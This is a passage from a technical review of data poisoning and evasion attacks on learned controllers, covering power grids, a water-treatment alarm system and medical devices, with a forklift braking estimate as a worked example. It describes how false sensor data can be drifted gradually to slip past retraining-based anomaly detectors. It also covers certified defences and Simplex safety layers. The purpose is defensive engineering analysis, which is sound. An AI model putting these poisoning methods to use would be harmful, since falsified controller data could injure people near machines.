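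The simulated attacker could change the measurements by at most 5%. It had no access to the grid's equations or the controllers' internals, but it could observe the measurements and query the controllers to see how they responded. The table gives the average reward over 200 test samples. Energy losses, overloaded lines and voltage violations lower the reward, so values closer to zero are better.

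| Controller | 6-node grid, no attack | 6-node grid, attack | 39-node grid, no attack | 39-node grid, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical model | −0.67 | −0.73 | −1.41 | −2.44 |
| PPO | −0.13 | −5.91 | −2.91 | −15.44 |
| A2C | −0.31 | −3.06 | −1.42 | −8.21 |

On the small grid, the learned controllers outperformed the conventional one when not under attack, but lost that advantage when attacked. Random errors of the same size did less damage than the attack. PPO's score on that grid fell to −3.11 with random errors and to −5.91 under attack, so a test with random sensor noise would have underestimated the danger. In another test, false measurements led PPO to charge a battery at peak demand, which overloaded a power line for more than 8 hours out of 24.

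Chen and colleagues also attacked a controller that switches lines to keep a power grid running. The attack cut the controller's average reward from 202 to 42, and the average time it kept the grid running from 17.9 steps to 4.9. Individual results varied enormously (the standard deviation without an attack was 138 steps), so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

All of these controllers had finished learning before they were attacked, so the attacks were evasion. Freezing a neural network protects it from poisoning after release, but not from evasion. The forklift is easier to assess because engineers can calculate its response. If false wheel data make a braking distance look 5% shorter, a deceleration sample of 1.5 m/s² becomes 1.58 m/s². Even if the estimate rose all the way to that value, the field would shrink by less than 7 cm.

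Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023), in *KnowSafe*, simulated faults and attacks on the controller of an artificial pancreas, which measures a patient's blood glucose and doses insulin automatically. They added a learned safety component that predicts hazards and corrects the dose. It prevented 92.8% of the hazards, compared with 50.9% for rules alone. But Zhou and colleagues assume that the component receives genuine sensor data, either because the attacker changes only the controller or because another program has already caught the false readings. The same success rate therefore can't be assumed for a forklift whose wheel sensor is the target.

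### Controllers computed from falsified records

In data-driven control, engineers record how a machine responds to commands and compute a controller from the record, without first building a physical model. This resembles the periodic retraining of the forklift fleet. An attacker who alters the record can influence the controller without touching the machine.

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, simulated a flexible mechanical transmission and recorded 512 data points. Their attacker could alter any point but change each signal only by a limited percentage of its overall size. The attacker knew the data and the method for computing the controller, but not the equations of the transmission. The table shows how often, over 512 simulations with random commands, the resulting control loop was unstable, meaning that disturbances grow instead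 of dying out.

| Change to the recorded commands | Sensor record changed by 1% | Changed by 3.7% | Changed by 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 34.4% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 0% | 54.7% | 88.9% |

The top row is most relevant to an attacker who holds a magnet near a forklift's wheel, because that attacker can falsify the sensor record but not the record of brake commands. When the attacker changed only the sensor record, at most 0.2% of the loops became unstable at any level tested. Russo and Proutiere describe the attack as "minimal but well-crafted changes in the dataset". That description fits changes to the sensor record better than a 20% change to the commands, which the maker could compare with the commands it actually gave.

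Larger changes to the sensor data didn't always make more loops unstable. When the experimenters used a single step command instead of random ones, a 20% change to the commands made 47.1% of the loops unstable with the smallest sensor change, but only 1.56% with the largest. The attacker was trying to maximise the controller's error, and a controller can perform badly while remaining stable. An assessor therefore can't test only the largest permitted change and assume that smaller ones are safer.

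Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, show that falsifying sensor records alone can lead software to compute an unstable controller. They simulated a chemical batch reactor for 15 steps and falsified every recorded state except the first, leaving the commands untouched. The software then computed a controller that was stable according to the falsified data but made the true reactor's state grow without limit. The attacker didn't need a model of the reactor or the method for computing the controller, and the attack also worked with moderate measurement noise.

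The attack requires a very large change to the data. Calculations from the published reactor model show that the fastest-growing part of the falsified record increases by a factor of about 1.6 per step, or almost 1,000 over the 15 steps, and changes sign at every step. An engineer who plotted the data would probably notice. Digge and colleagues call the attack difficult to detect because the falsified record is consistent with a possible linear system, but that system behaves nothing like the reactor.

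Small changes to the sensor record had almost no effect on the transmission, while a huge change ruined the reactor's controller. The two studies used different systems and different ways of computing the controller, so their results don't show how large a change must be to become dangerous.

Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021), in *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, used a more realistic setting, a detailed simulation of a real apartment in Stockholm. They computed temperature controllers from recorded data and found that subtle changes to the data could make the controllers perform much worse. Even without an attack, 8 of 50 controllers missed the researchers' performance standard when the test commands were chosen carelessly and only 100 data points were recorded. With 1,000 points, all 50 met it. Poor performance is therefore weak evidence that someone has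 tampered with the data.

### Can anyone notice the alteration?

An attacker can replace the recorded commands with different random commands that have the same statistical properties, and a test that looks only at the commands can't detect the change. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) simulates this attack on a simple system. As the amount of data grew, the estimated effect of the commands went to zero, which on a forklift would amount to learning that the brakes have no effect.

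A different test easily detects this attack. It uses the F-statistic, which measures how strongly the data indicate that the commands have an effect. With 1,000 samples, the F-statistic was about 233 for the genuine record and 0.15 for the falsified one. Anyone who knows that the brakes work would reject the falsified record. Russo therefore also designed an attack that passes the usual statistical tests, including tests of whether the remaining errors look random, and showed in simulation that it still distorts the estimate. He points out that even a small alteration can be detected. In practice, a maker gains more from comparing the data with what it knows about its own truck than from general tests for randomness.

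An attacker can also mislead a learner without altering any record. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse situation, in which a defender misleads an attacker. An intruder watches a simulated aircraft to learn how best to disturb it, and the defender temporarily changes how the aircraft responds. The intruder measures everything correctly but learns an attack that does less harm. Because the defender knows the aircraft's equations, it can steer the intruder towards a result chosen in advance, whichever learning method the intruder uses. Fotiadis and colleagues note that misleading a legitimate controller is mathematically easier for an attacker.

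An employee who makes the forklift stop on the driest part of a warehouse floor misleads it in much the same way. The employee doesn't need equations but has less control than the aircraft's defender, because nobody can make the floor drier than it is.

### Alarm systems that learn from plant data

In the studies above, engineers compute a controller once from a fixed set of recorded data. Experiments on industrial alarm systems come closer to a machine that keeps learning. These systems learn what normal sensor readings look like and raise an alarm when new readings deviate too far. Because pumps age and processes change, operators regularly retrain the systems on recent data. An attacker who falsifies that data may get a system to accept abnormal readings as normal.

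Two studies used recordings from SWaT, a small water treatment plant built for research in Singapore, and reached opposite conclusions. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found that an alarm system that relies on a neural network resisted all ten relevant attempts to poison it. Later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) reported successful attacks on the same type of network.

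In the later study, the attacker controls one sensor, such as the gauge that reports the water level in a tank, and wants to report a false level so that the tank overflows or runs empty. Reporting that level straight away would trigger the alarm, so the attacker first shifts the readings gradually over several rounds of retraining. The alarm system has to accept each altered sequence as normal without starting to raise false alarms about genuine readings, which would attract attention.

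Kravchik and colleagues tested two ways of generating the false readings on seven attacks, each with four settings of the alarm system. The simpler method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations and the more elaborate one in 20. A successful attack needed between 1 and 39 poisoned sequences. In tests with artificial signals, however, the attacker often needed several times as much poisoned data as the original training set contained.

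The alarm system's settings strongly affected how well the attacks worked. At the initial alarm threshold of 0.2, two attacks in which the false reading changed slowly needed only one or two poisoned sequences. At 0.1, one of these attacks failed except when the alarm system processed very short stretches of data. The threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms on the SWaT data, so a lower setting could have given this plant much more protection. A plant with noisier sensors might not be able to set the threshold that low without false alarms.

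The forklift could use a similar threshold. Suppose the truck rejects any sample more than 0.1 m/s² above its current estimate. Ten samples of 2.0 would otherwise raise the estimate from 1.5 to 1.83. Under this rule, each accepted sample can raise it by at most 0.01, so the attacker needs 33 samples to reach 1.83. This makes the attack slower and easier to detect, but doesn't stop it.

In February, the available evidence was that ten attacks had failed, but by December two of the same researchers had attacks that worked. A safety certificate based on a list of failed attacks could become outdated just as quickly.

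### How evasion and poisoning compare

The experiments differ in how long the attacker needs access and in what effects remain afterwards. None involved a fleet, so the last column of the table contains inferences rather than measured results.

| Attack | Access needed | Does the harm outlast the access? | Can it reach a whole fleet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a sensor or a trained controller | While the harm happens | No | Only if the attacker repeats it on each truck |
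| Altering stored records | Once, before the next version is computed | Yes, until somebody computes a new version from clean data | Yes, if all trucks learn from the same records |
| Falsifying a sensor that supplies learning data | During many samples | Yes, until genuine samples outweigh the false ones | Only as far as that truck's samples count in the shared data |

A forklift that updates itself after every stop gradually corrects the error. After ten false samples have raised the estimate to 1.83, the truck needs 17 genuine stops on a wet floor before its field is within 5 cm of the correct length. At 200 stops in a working day of about 14 hours, that takes over an hour, and possibly much longer because a short field triggers fewer stops. A forklift retrained monthly keeps using the wrong value until the next version, which may also be wrong if nobody has removed the false samples from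 the store by then.

After poisoning the data, an attacker sometimes has to act again to cause harm. In the water plant, poisoning only silences the alarm, and the attacker must still control the gauge when they want the tank to overflow. On the forklift, the short field is itself the hazard, and a person who steps in front of the truck on a wet floor can get hurt without any further action by the attacker.

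Sharing data across a fleet protects against a single false sensor. If 1,000 trucks on wet floors contribute equally to an average and one reports 2.0 instead of 1.5, the average rises only to 1.5005. An attacker would have to falsify 40% of the samples in the same way to raise it to 1.7. An intruder on the server can falsify that many, and every truck then receives the wrong value with the next update.

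The protection also shrinks when the maker sorts the data by floor, as the hazard analysis recommends. If only three trucks work at a wet loading dock, one falsified sensor supplies a third of the samples for that floor and raises the average to 1.67, which makes the field 13 cm too short. The maker has to choose between a large pool that mixes different floors and small pools that a single truck can corrupt.

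### What the attackers knew

Some experiments give the attacker more information than a real one could expect. Kravchik and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything about the alarm system, including its learned parameters and retraining schedule. They defend this assumption by noting that state-sponsored groups often attack industrial plants. They also had no access to the plant, so they applied the false readings to recordings of normal operation and did not test whether a real tank would have overflowed.

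This does not justify dismissing the whole field. In the grid study by Chen and colleagues, the attacker only queried the controllers, and in the reactor study the attacker needed only the recorded data. It is still a lot to assume that an outsider could access those records, but a technician or a supplier who maintains the server plausibly could.

### Real incidents

Experiments show what false sensor data can do to a controller, but not how often such attacks happen. The Triton attackers reached real safety controllers in 2017, but they changed software rather than learning data. Accident statistics don't help much either. Zhou and colleagues count 92 recalls and 2.73 million adverse event reports for artificial pancreas systems over about a decade. These totals don't separate attacks from ordinary faults, let alone identify cases in which false data changed what a device learned.

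A forklift whose controller had learned from falsified sensor data would be just as hard to recognise in such statistics. After a collision, an investigator might find an intact scanner, working brakes and a braking deceleration estimate of 1.83 m/s². A magnet, a loose connector or a week of dry weather could each have produced that estimate.

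## How far poisoned data can move a learned controller

Experiments show that false data can mislead a controller, but a manufacturer also needs to know the worst that a given amount of false data can do. Simple arithmetic answers this for the forklift, but the answer for a neural network depends on proofs that researchers have mostly tested on small models, and on assumptions about the attacker that may not hold in a warehouse.

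### Drift in parameters, behaviour and risk

Drift is the change in a controller since its last approved version, whatever caused it. Engineers can measure it in three ways. In the table, θ₀ stands for the approved parameters, θₜ for the current ones, and f(θ, s) for what the controller does in situation s.

| Kind of drift | Formula | On the forklift |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | size of θₜ − θ₀ | Change in the braking estimate a |
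| Behaviour | largest difference between f(θₜ, s) and f(θ₀, s) over all situations s | Change in the length of the protective field |
| Risk | Rₜ − R₀, where R is the expected harm | Change in how often and how hard the truck hits people |

A limit on parameter drift doesn't by itself limit behaviour. At 2 m/s, the forklift's field is 0.6 + 2/a metres long, where a is the estimated braking deceleration in m/s². If the estimate rises from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s², the field shrinks by 67 cm. The same drift from 3.5 to 4.0 m/s² shrinks it by only 7 cm. To convert a limit on drift into a limit on behaviour, an engineer needs to know how steeply behaviour depends on the parameter. Here the slope has magnitude 2/a².

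Networks make this harder because the effects of their layers multiply. If a signal passes through ten layers that each multiply it by a weight of 1, raising every weight by 10% multiplies the output by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Conversely, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes many weights without changing any output.

Risk also does not rise in proportion to the change in behaviour. If the field is s metres too short and a person steps in at its far edge, the truck hits them at a speed of √(2as), where a is the true deceleration. On a dry floor, a field 1 cm too short means a collision at 0.2 m/s, and 9 cm means 0.6 m/s. The first centimetre therefore adds the most speed, and even a limit of 5 cm still allows a collision at almost 0.45 m/s. Risk can also rise when neither the parameters nor the behaviour has changed, for example when the warehouse opens an aisle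 to pedestrians.

### False readings and the braking estimate

The update rule in the earlier examples moved the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new sample. A more cautious maker might choose a hundredth:

a′ = (1 − η)·a + η·x, with η = 0.01

Here x is the new reading and η is the learning rate. Suppose the software accepts any reading from 1 to 4 m/s², to keep unusual but genuine ones. Suppose also that genuine readings on the dry floor average 2 m/s². An attacker who controls every reading would report 4 m/s² each time. After k of these readings, the estimate is 4 − 2 × 0.99ᵏ.

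| False readings in a row | Estimate (m/s²) | Field (m) | Impact speed on a dry floor (m/s) | Impact speed on a wet floor (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.19 | 1.51 | 0.59 | 1.12 |
| 69 | 3.00 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| 200 | 3.73 | 1.14 | 1.36 | 1.55 |
| No end | 4.00 | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.58 |

At 200 stops in a 14-hour day, the attacker needs just under five hours to bring the estimate to 3. At the old learning rate of 0.1, seven falsified readings would have been enough. But slower learning also delays correct updates. When the floor turns wet, the truck needs 161 stops with accurate readings to bring its estimate from 2.0 to within 0.1 of the true value of 1.5, compared with 16 stops at the old rate.

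Usually some readings will be honest. If a share e of them is false and the rest average 2, the estimate settles around

(1 − e) × 2 + e × 4 = 2 + 2e

With 5% false readings, the long-run mean is 2.1 and the field is about 5 cm too short for the dry floor. With 25%, the mean is 2.5 and the field is 20 cm too short. The learning rate affects how quickly the estimate reaches the long-run mean and how much it fluctuates, but it doesn't change the mean itself because it doesn't appear in this formula.

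### Where to put the ceiling

A ceiling on the braking estimate works fairly well on a dry floor but not on a wet one. The maker knows that the truck brakes at about 2 m/s² on a dry floor, so it might set the ceiling at 2.2 m/s² to allow for a little scatter. The shortest possible field is then 1.51 m, which is 9 cm too short on the dry floor. On a wet floor, the same field is 42 cm too short, and the truck hits a person at 1.13 m/s.

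As in the earlier examples, when every reading may be false, only capping the estimate at 1.5 m/s², the worst true value, keeps the field at 1.93 m or more. Learning can then only lengthen the field, but an attacker can still use this to slow the truck down. After 69 false readings of 1 m/s², the estimate falls from 1.5 to 1.25 m/s² and the field grows to 2.2 m, which will make it detect many rack posts.

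The ceiling's effect also depends on where the software applies it. Suppose the programmers cap only the value that the stop function uses and let the stored estimate rise to 4 m/s². If the tyres then wear until the truck brakes at only 1.3 m/s² in the wet, the stored estimate needs 259 genuine stops to fall below 1.5 m/s², and the field doesn't lengthen until then. Capping the stored estimate after every update avoids this delay, because the first genuine reading below 1.5 m/s² then has an immediate effect.

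### When the filter moves with the average

A similar rule has a long history in intrusion detection, which monitors web traffic much as the water plant's alarm system monitors sensor readings. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a program that keeps an average of past data and accepts a new item only if it lies within a distance r of that average. The program then moves the average towards the accepted item by 1/n of the distance between them, which is the forklift's update rule when n = 100.

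The two cases differ because the forklift's filter has a fixed range of 1 to 4, which limits the total drift, while the program's zone of acceptance moves with the average. An attacker who controls all the data can place every item on the same edge of the zone, and each one moves the average and the zone by r/n. After i items the average has moved by i·r/n, and it can keep moving without limit. The filter discussed earlier, which rejects any sample more than 0.1 m/s² above the current estimate, has the same weakness.

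Kloft and Laskov also considered a program that never discards old data. Each new item counts for less than the one before, and i false items move the average by at most r·ln(1 + i/n). To move it by three radii from a starting set of 100, the attacker needs about 1,900 items instead of 300. If a forklift has a year's memory of 73,000 honest stops at 2 m/s², an attacker would need 73,000 false readings of 4 to raise the average to 3. But such a truck is secure mainly because it has almost stopped learning, so its average would also take months to reflect worn tyres.

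Kloft and Laskov simulated a learner that forgets the stored item most similar to each new one, which should preserve variety. The attack still progressed at a steady rate. It went faster when each item had more dimensions, which is discouraging for controllers that learn from cameras rather than from a single number.

The results are much better when the attacker controls only a share ν of the data. False items pull the average outwards by r each time, while honest ones pull it back by its present displacement d. The two balance when ν·r = (1 − ν)·d, so on average the displacement never exceeds

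d = r·ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the average by about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts. With 50% of the data the limit is one radius, and with 90% it is nine. A fixed filter of the same radius would limit the displacement to 0.5 radii at 50% and 0.9 radii at 90%, so letting the filter move makes the most difference when the attacker controls a large share of the data.

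The proof assumes that each item is false with the same probability, independently of the others, that honest data keep the same average, and that the program accepts every honest item. Kloft and Laskov admit that the last assumption is artificial, because a displaced zone starts to reject honest data. They therefore proved a second bound for a program that restores a safe state and stops updating when its false alarm rate exceeds a limit α. With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, the bound rises from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

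They tested the theory on 2,950 normal web requests and 69 attacks from 20 classes. Depending on the class, the attacker would have needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For one attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%, so the bound is close to what an attacker can achieve. The theory also assumes that the honest average stays the same, which is a problem for the forklift because it learns in response to changes in the floor.

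### Filters, votes and medians

The proofs for more complicated models belong to a field called certified robustness. In this field, a certificate is a mathematical proof, not a test house's document, that the damage from any attack of a stated kind stays within a given limit. It covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet, which is an advantage over a list of failed attacks. The water-plant studies showed that such a list can go out of date within a year.

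Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed simple classifiers whose developers remove outliers and then train on the remaining data. The attacker knows the method and all the clean data, and can add a certain proportion of false items but cannot alter the clean ones. The bound on the error rate is approximate and assumes that the model performs about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter does little harm to the clean data.

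An idealised filter that knew the true centre of each class protected a classifier that told handwritten ones from sevens. No attack could push the error above 7%, even when the attacker added false items equal to 30% of the honest ones. The same amount of poison raised the error to 40% when the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. On a film-review dataset, adding 3% false reviews raised the error from 12% to 23% even with the idealised filter. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's many irrelevant features, which give an attacker more ways to disguise false reviews.

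The forklift's maker should therefore set the accepted range from its own braking trials, not from data the truck collects. But error rates like these are averages over all cases. If one stop in twenty is on a wet floor, a controller that gets every wet stop wrong and every dry stop right has an error rate of only 5%.

Another approach splits the training data into many groups, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. Suppose 101 models decide whether an object is a person, and 80 vote yes. Each altered sample belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote. An attacker who alters 29 samples leaves at least 51 yes votes, so the decision stands. The method can be used without knowing how the models learn, but each model sees only a small part of the data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024)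 reports that such methods use hundreds or thousands of groups.

*COPA* (2022) applies the idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from recorded runs alone. It assigns each whole run to a group based only on the run's content, trains one policy per group and combines their votes. If runs were assigned by order of arrival instead, one extra run could shift all the later ones into different groups and change every vote. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the same problem.

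All of this works for a dataset collected once. If a magnet at a truck's wheel falsified the data from every stop, a certificate against 29 altered samples would cover about two hours of stops. Such a certificate suits monthly retraining on fleet data far better than learning after every stop, provided the attacker can alter only a few samples a month.

For a single number such as the braking estimate, the median is the equivalent of a vote. If the maker divides the fleet's stops into 101 groups, averages each group and takes the middle value, an attacker who spoils 50 groups can't push the result above the highest honest group average. But robust averaging limits the influence of any minority of readings, including the honest readings from wet stops that show the danger on this truck. With one wet stop in twenty, the median of the individual readings is exactly the dry value, 2.0.

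The maker could instead use a low percentile, such as the value that only 1% of readings fall below. If 5% of stops are wet, this value is 1.5. Raising it would be dangerous, but an attacker adding high readings would have to supply more than 80% of the data to do so. An attacker could lower it with slightly more than 1% of the data, but that would only slow the truck. A few weeks of dry weather would still raise it to 2.0 without any attacker.

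### Following every possible training run

Sosnin and colleagues approach the problem from the parameters. They want to know which values a model could end up with if an attacker altered up to n of the samples in each training step. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The certificate follows this process with a range for each weight instead of a single value:

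1. Start with the known initial weights, so that each range has zero width.
2. For the next batch of data, bound every shift that any permitted alteration could cause, for any weights within the present ranges.
3. Widen the ranges accordingly, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.

At the end, every model the attacker could have produced lies within the ranges, and a further calculation bounds their worst behaviour. If the attacker may insert arbitrary data, the developers must also use clipping, which limits how far any one sample can shift the weights. The forklift's accepted range sets such a limit, because a reading of at most 4 can raise an estimate of 2 by no more than 0.02.

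Engineers can calculate exactly how far false readings can move the forklift's estimate. If an attacker falsifies ten of a hundred readings and the rest are 2.0, the highest possible final estimate is 2.19. This happens when the ten false readings come last, because the effect of each reading fades over time.

The general method can be far less precise, because it treats quantities as independent when they aren't. One gradient step on the forklift's estimate is a′ = a − 0.01 × (a − x), in which a appears twice. A program that tracks only ranges uses the highest a in one place and the lowest in the other, even though a has the same value in both places. The table shows the result if every reading may be false.

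| Readings | Highest estimate actually possible (m/s²) | Upper limit from simple range tracking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 3.00 | 3.73 |
| 200 | 3.73 | 11.9 |

The limit of 11.9 is sound, meaning the true value never exceeds it, but useless. For the forklift, an engineer can fix this by writing the rule as 0.99a + 0.01x, where a appears only once, but a network's gradient usually can't be rewritten this way. Computing the exact range is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast on every large network, and Sosnin and colleagues accept looser limits to gain speed. Their datasets came from energy consumption, medical imaging and autonomous driving. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tightens the ranges with mixed-integer programming, an optimisation technique that can represent a network's on-off switching.

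Longer training is still difficult to certify because the certificate covers a set number of steps and the ranges tend to widen with each one. A truck that learns throughout its working life would periodically need a new starting point with checked weights.

### Attackers who react to the learning

The methods for fixed datasets assume that the attacker acts before training begins, but a person beside a forklift can watch how the field changes and choose the next false reading accordingly. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) derived a limit for an attacker who sees everything the learner does and reacts at each step. To their knowledge, theirs is the first general framework for certifying learners against such an attacker.

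The proof uses a bookkeeping trick. The analyst picks a function λ of the parameters, which works like a savings account. Whatever the attacker does, the long-run average loss can't exceed the largest possible value of

loss(a) + expected λ(a′) − λ(a)

over all estimates a and all permitted false readings. The attacker may trade loss today for a higher balance tomorrow, but the balance can't grow for ever, so it cancels out of the average.

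In the forklift example, the loss is the overestimate, a − 2, and we choose λ(a) = 100a. One update changes λ on average by 100 × 0.01 × (expected x − a), which equals expected x − a. Adding the loss gives expected x − 2, which is at most 2e if a share e of the readings is false. So even an attacker who reacts to every update cannot push the long-run mean above 2 + 2e. Reacting gains nothing on average here because the update rule is so simple, but it can help a great deal against more complex learners.

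Bose and colleagues worked out the certificate for two kinds of learner. The first estimates an average with the forklift's rule, sometimes adding random noise as a defence, and they tested it on 20-dimensional data. The second is a linear classifier, which they tested on small images with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and on helpfulness scores for chatbot answers. In the image tests, none of the attacks they tried did more damage than the certificate allowed. They leave deep networks to future work.

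### Why a low average isn't enough

The certificate from Bose and colleagues limits a long-run average and assumes that each reading is false with a fixed probability. If an attacker instead falsifies 100 of the truck's 1,000 stops in a five-day week, all in a row on Wednesday, the share is still 10% and the average estimate over repeated weeks is still 2.2. But by the hundredth false reading the estimate has climbed to 3.27 and the field is 39 cm too short even for a dry floor, so the limit on the average does not protect someone who steps in front of the truck that afternoon.

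The same problem affects regret, a common measure of performance in online learning. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Good algorithms often guarantee that regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of decisions, so the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero.

If each stop at which the field is too short counts as one unit of loss, a fixed estimate of 1.5 incurs no loss. Over 73,000 stops in a year, a learner with a regret of √73,000 may be wrong about 270 times. That average of 0.4% is excellent, but it amounts to roughly one dangerous stop every 19 working hours. PL d, the level the forklift's stop function needs, allows at most one dangerous hardware failure per million hours.

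The bad stops probably won't be spread evenly, because a learner makes most of its mistakes just after conditions change, such as when the truck moves from a dry aisle to a wet loading dock. A guarantee for a safety function therefore has to hold at every moment, and the ceiling of 1.5 holds for every stop.

### Approving a whole set of weights

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit how far updates can move a neural network's weights. Before any updates, the method computes a region around the current weights and proves that every model within it meets a performance requirement. After each training step, the software moves any weight that has left the region back to its nearest edge. The guarantee then holds for any data and any training method, regardless of what share of the data is false.

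This region is an approved parameter set, which for the forklift is the range from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s². Proving that a region is safe is harder than proving that one fixed network is safe, because an engineer has to show good behaviour across many inputs for every combination of weights in the region, and there are infinitely many combinations. Even the corners are too many to check, since a box with 1,000 weights has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, and testing corners isn't enough unless behaviour changes steadily in one direction between them.

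The mathematics also changes when the weights can vary, because each layer multiplies unknown signals by unknown weights instead of known constants, and the uncertainty compounds from layer to layer. In a network of ten layers, each with a single weight between 0.9 and 1.1, an input of 1 can produce any output from 0.35 to 2.6.

To keep the calculation manageable, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues bound the output separately for each test input. This can overstate the worst error rate in a region of weights. Suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight w between −1 and 1, and any output above 0.5 is an error. Weights above 0.5 cause an error on the input 1, and weights below −0.5 cause an error on the input −1. No weight fails on both inputs, so the true worst error rate is 50%, but separate bounds give 100%.

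The bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider. The effect is strongest in the first layers because later layers amplify their uncertainty, so in a deep network the first layers may end up practically frozen. The experiments were therefore small. One trained a network with two convolutional layers and a final dense layer on handwritten digits. Those on photographs and text used a large frozen network and updated only a single linear layer at the end.

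A safe region can also leave a controller little room to learn. In a test with digits, a network confined to an ordinary safe region reached only 20% accuracy on a second task, but 73% when the researchers used some data from that task to choose the region. A manufacturer rarely has data in advance from the floor where its machine will work next year. The forklift has the same problem, since its safe region excludes every estimate the warehouse owner would like to use.

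The guarantee also covers only average accuracy, not each input, and it depends on a finite test set. With 10,000 independent test cases and 99.9% confidence, the formula used by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues requires a margin of 1.9 percentage points. That margin is acceptable for classifying digits, but showing with the same confidence that errors occur in fewer than one case in a million would take about 7 million error-free cases, even with a method designed for rare events. Those cases must also come from the conditions the machine will meet in use.

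### What any such limit takes for granted

The results for partial control apply only if the attacker's share of the data is known. That is a reasonable assumption for a website, where an attacker has to generate traffic to compete with thousands of honest visitors. But when a truck learns only from its own wheel sensors, a magnet near the wheel can falsify all of its readings. Pooling data across trucks helps little when only three work at the wet dock. If one of them reports a deceleration of 4 m/s² instead of 1.5, the average becomes 2.33 and the protective field is 48 cm too short. A maker can cap the attacker's share by limiting how many readings it takes from each truck, but only if it can tell the trucks apart and the attacker can't reach several of them.

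Bounded readings are easier to guarantee, since a few lines of software can reject everything outside a range. The range deserves more attention than it usually gets. If braking trials show that the truck never exceeds 2.2 m/s² on any floor, a limit of 4 m/s² lets an attacker submit readings higher than any real one. With a limit of 2.2 m/s², an attacker who falsifies every reading can move the controller no further than one who falsifies 10% of them under the higher limit.

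All of these guarantees also assume that the initial model meets the safety requirement. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that if it doesn't, no update method can be safe, because the new data might be empty and leave the model unchanged. A forklift that leaves the factory with an estimate of 2.0 is already unsafe on a wet floor. Similarly, if a technician restarts the forklift from a backup it made during an attack, the proof starts from a poisoned value, so the maker has to protect the approved starting value separately from the learned one.

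The approved set must also be correct. The ceiling of 1.5 m/s² comes from braking trials on the floors the designers foresaw. If hydraulic oil leaks onto the concrete and the truck brakes at only 1.2 m/s², it needs 2.27 m to stop, and the shortest approved field is 33 cm too short. Unfalsified readings taken on the oil would lengthen the field, but with a learning rate of 0.01 the first one would add less than half a centimetre.

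## Safety layers that do not learn, and the sensors they rely on

A ceiling of 1.5 m/s² on the braking estimate protects people on every floor the designers foresaw, but it leaves the stop function very little to learn. The maker can instead take learning out of the stop function altogether. A learned controller then plans the routes and chooses the speeds, and a separate safety layer that doesn't learn overrides it before the truck reaches a hazardous state. Only the safety layer gets a certificate. The maker doesn't have to prove anything about the learned controller, because the safety layer has to work whatever the controller commands, including commands it learned from falsified data.

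*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting what the learned controller may do, without trying to verify it fully. This avoids proofs about millions of weights, but the maker instead needs evidence about the safety layer, the machine's physics and the sensors.

### Switching to a simple controller

The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 publication by Sha, has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple backup controller that engineers can analyse, and a monitor that selects which of the two drives the machine. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, and have since applied it to aircraft and spacecraft, where such supervision during operation is called runtime assurance.

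Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built one for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep balanced upright on a rotating arm. Their learned controller was a small neural network with 769 parameters. The system works like this:

1. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor combines the angles and speeds of the rod and the arm into a single number, the instability index. It is 0 at perfect balance, and below 1 the backup should still be able to rescue the rod.
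2. While the index stays below 1, the network controls the motor.
3. If the index reaches 1, or the network's output arrives too late, the monitor switches to the backup.
4. The backup keeps control until the index has fallen to 0.1, and then the network takes over again.

The gap between 1 and 0.1 stops the system from switching back and forth between the network and the backup. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control of it and the backup recovered it. The monitor's switching rule does not depend on how the network works, so the network can be retrained without affecting the safety argument.

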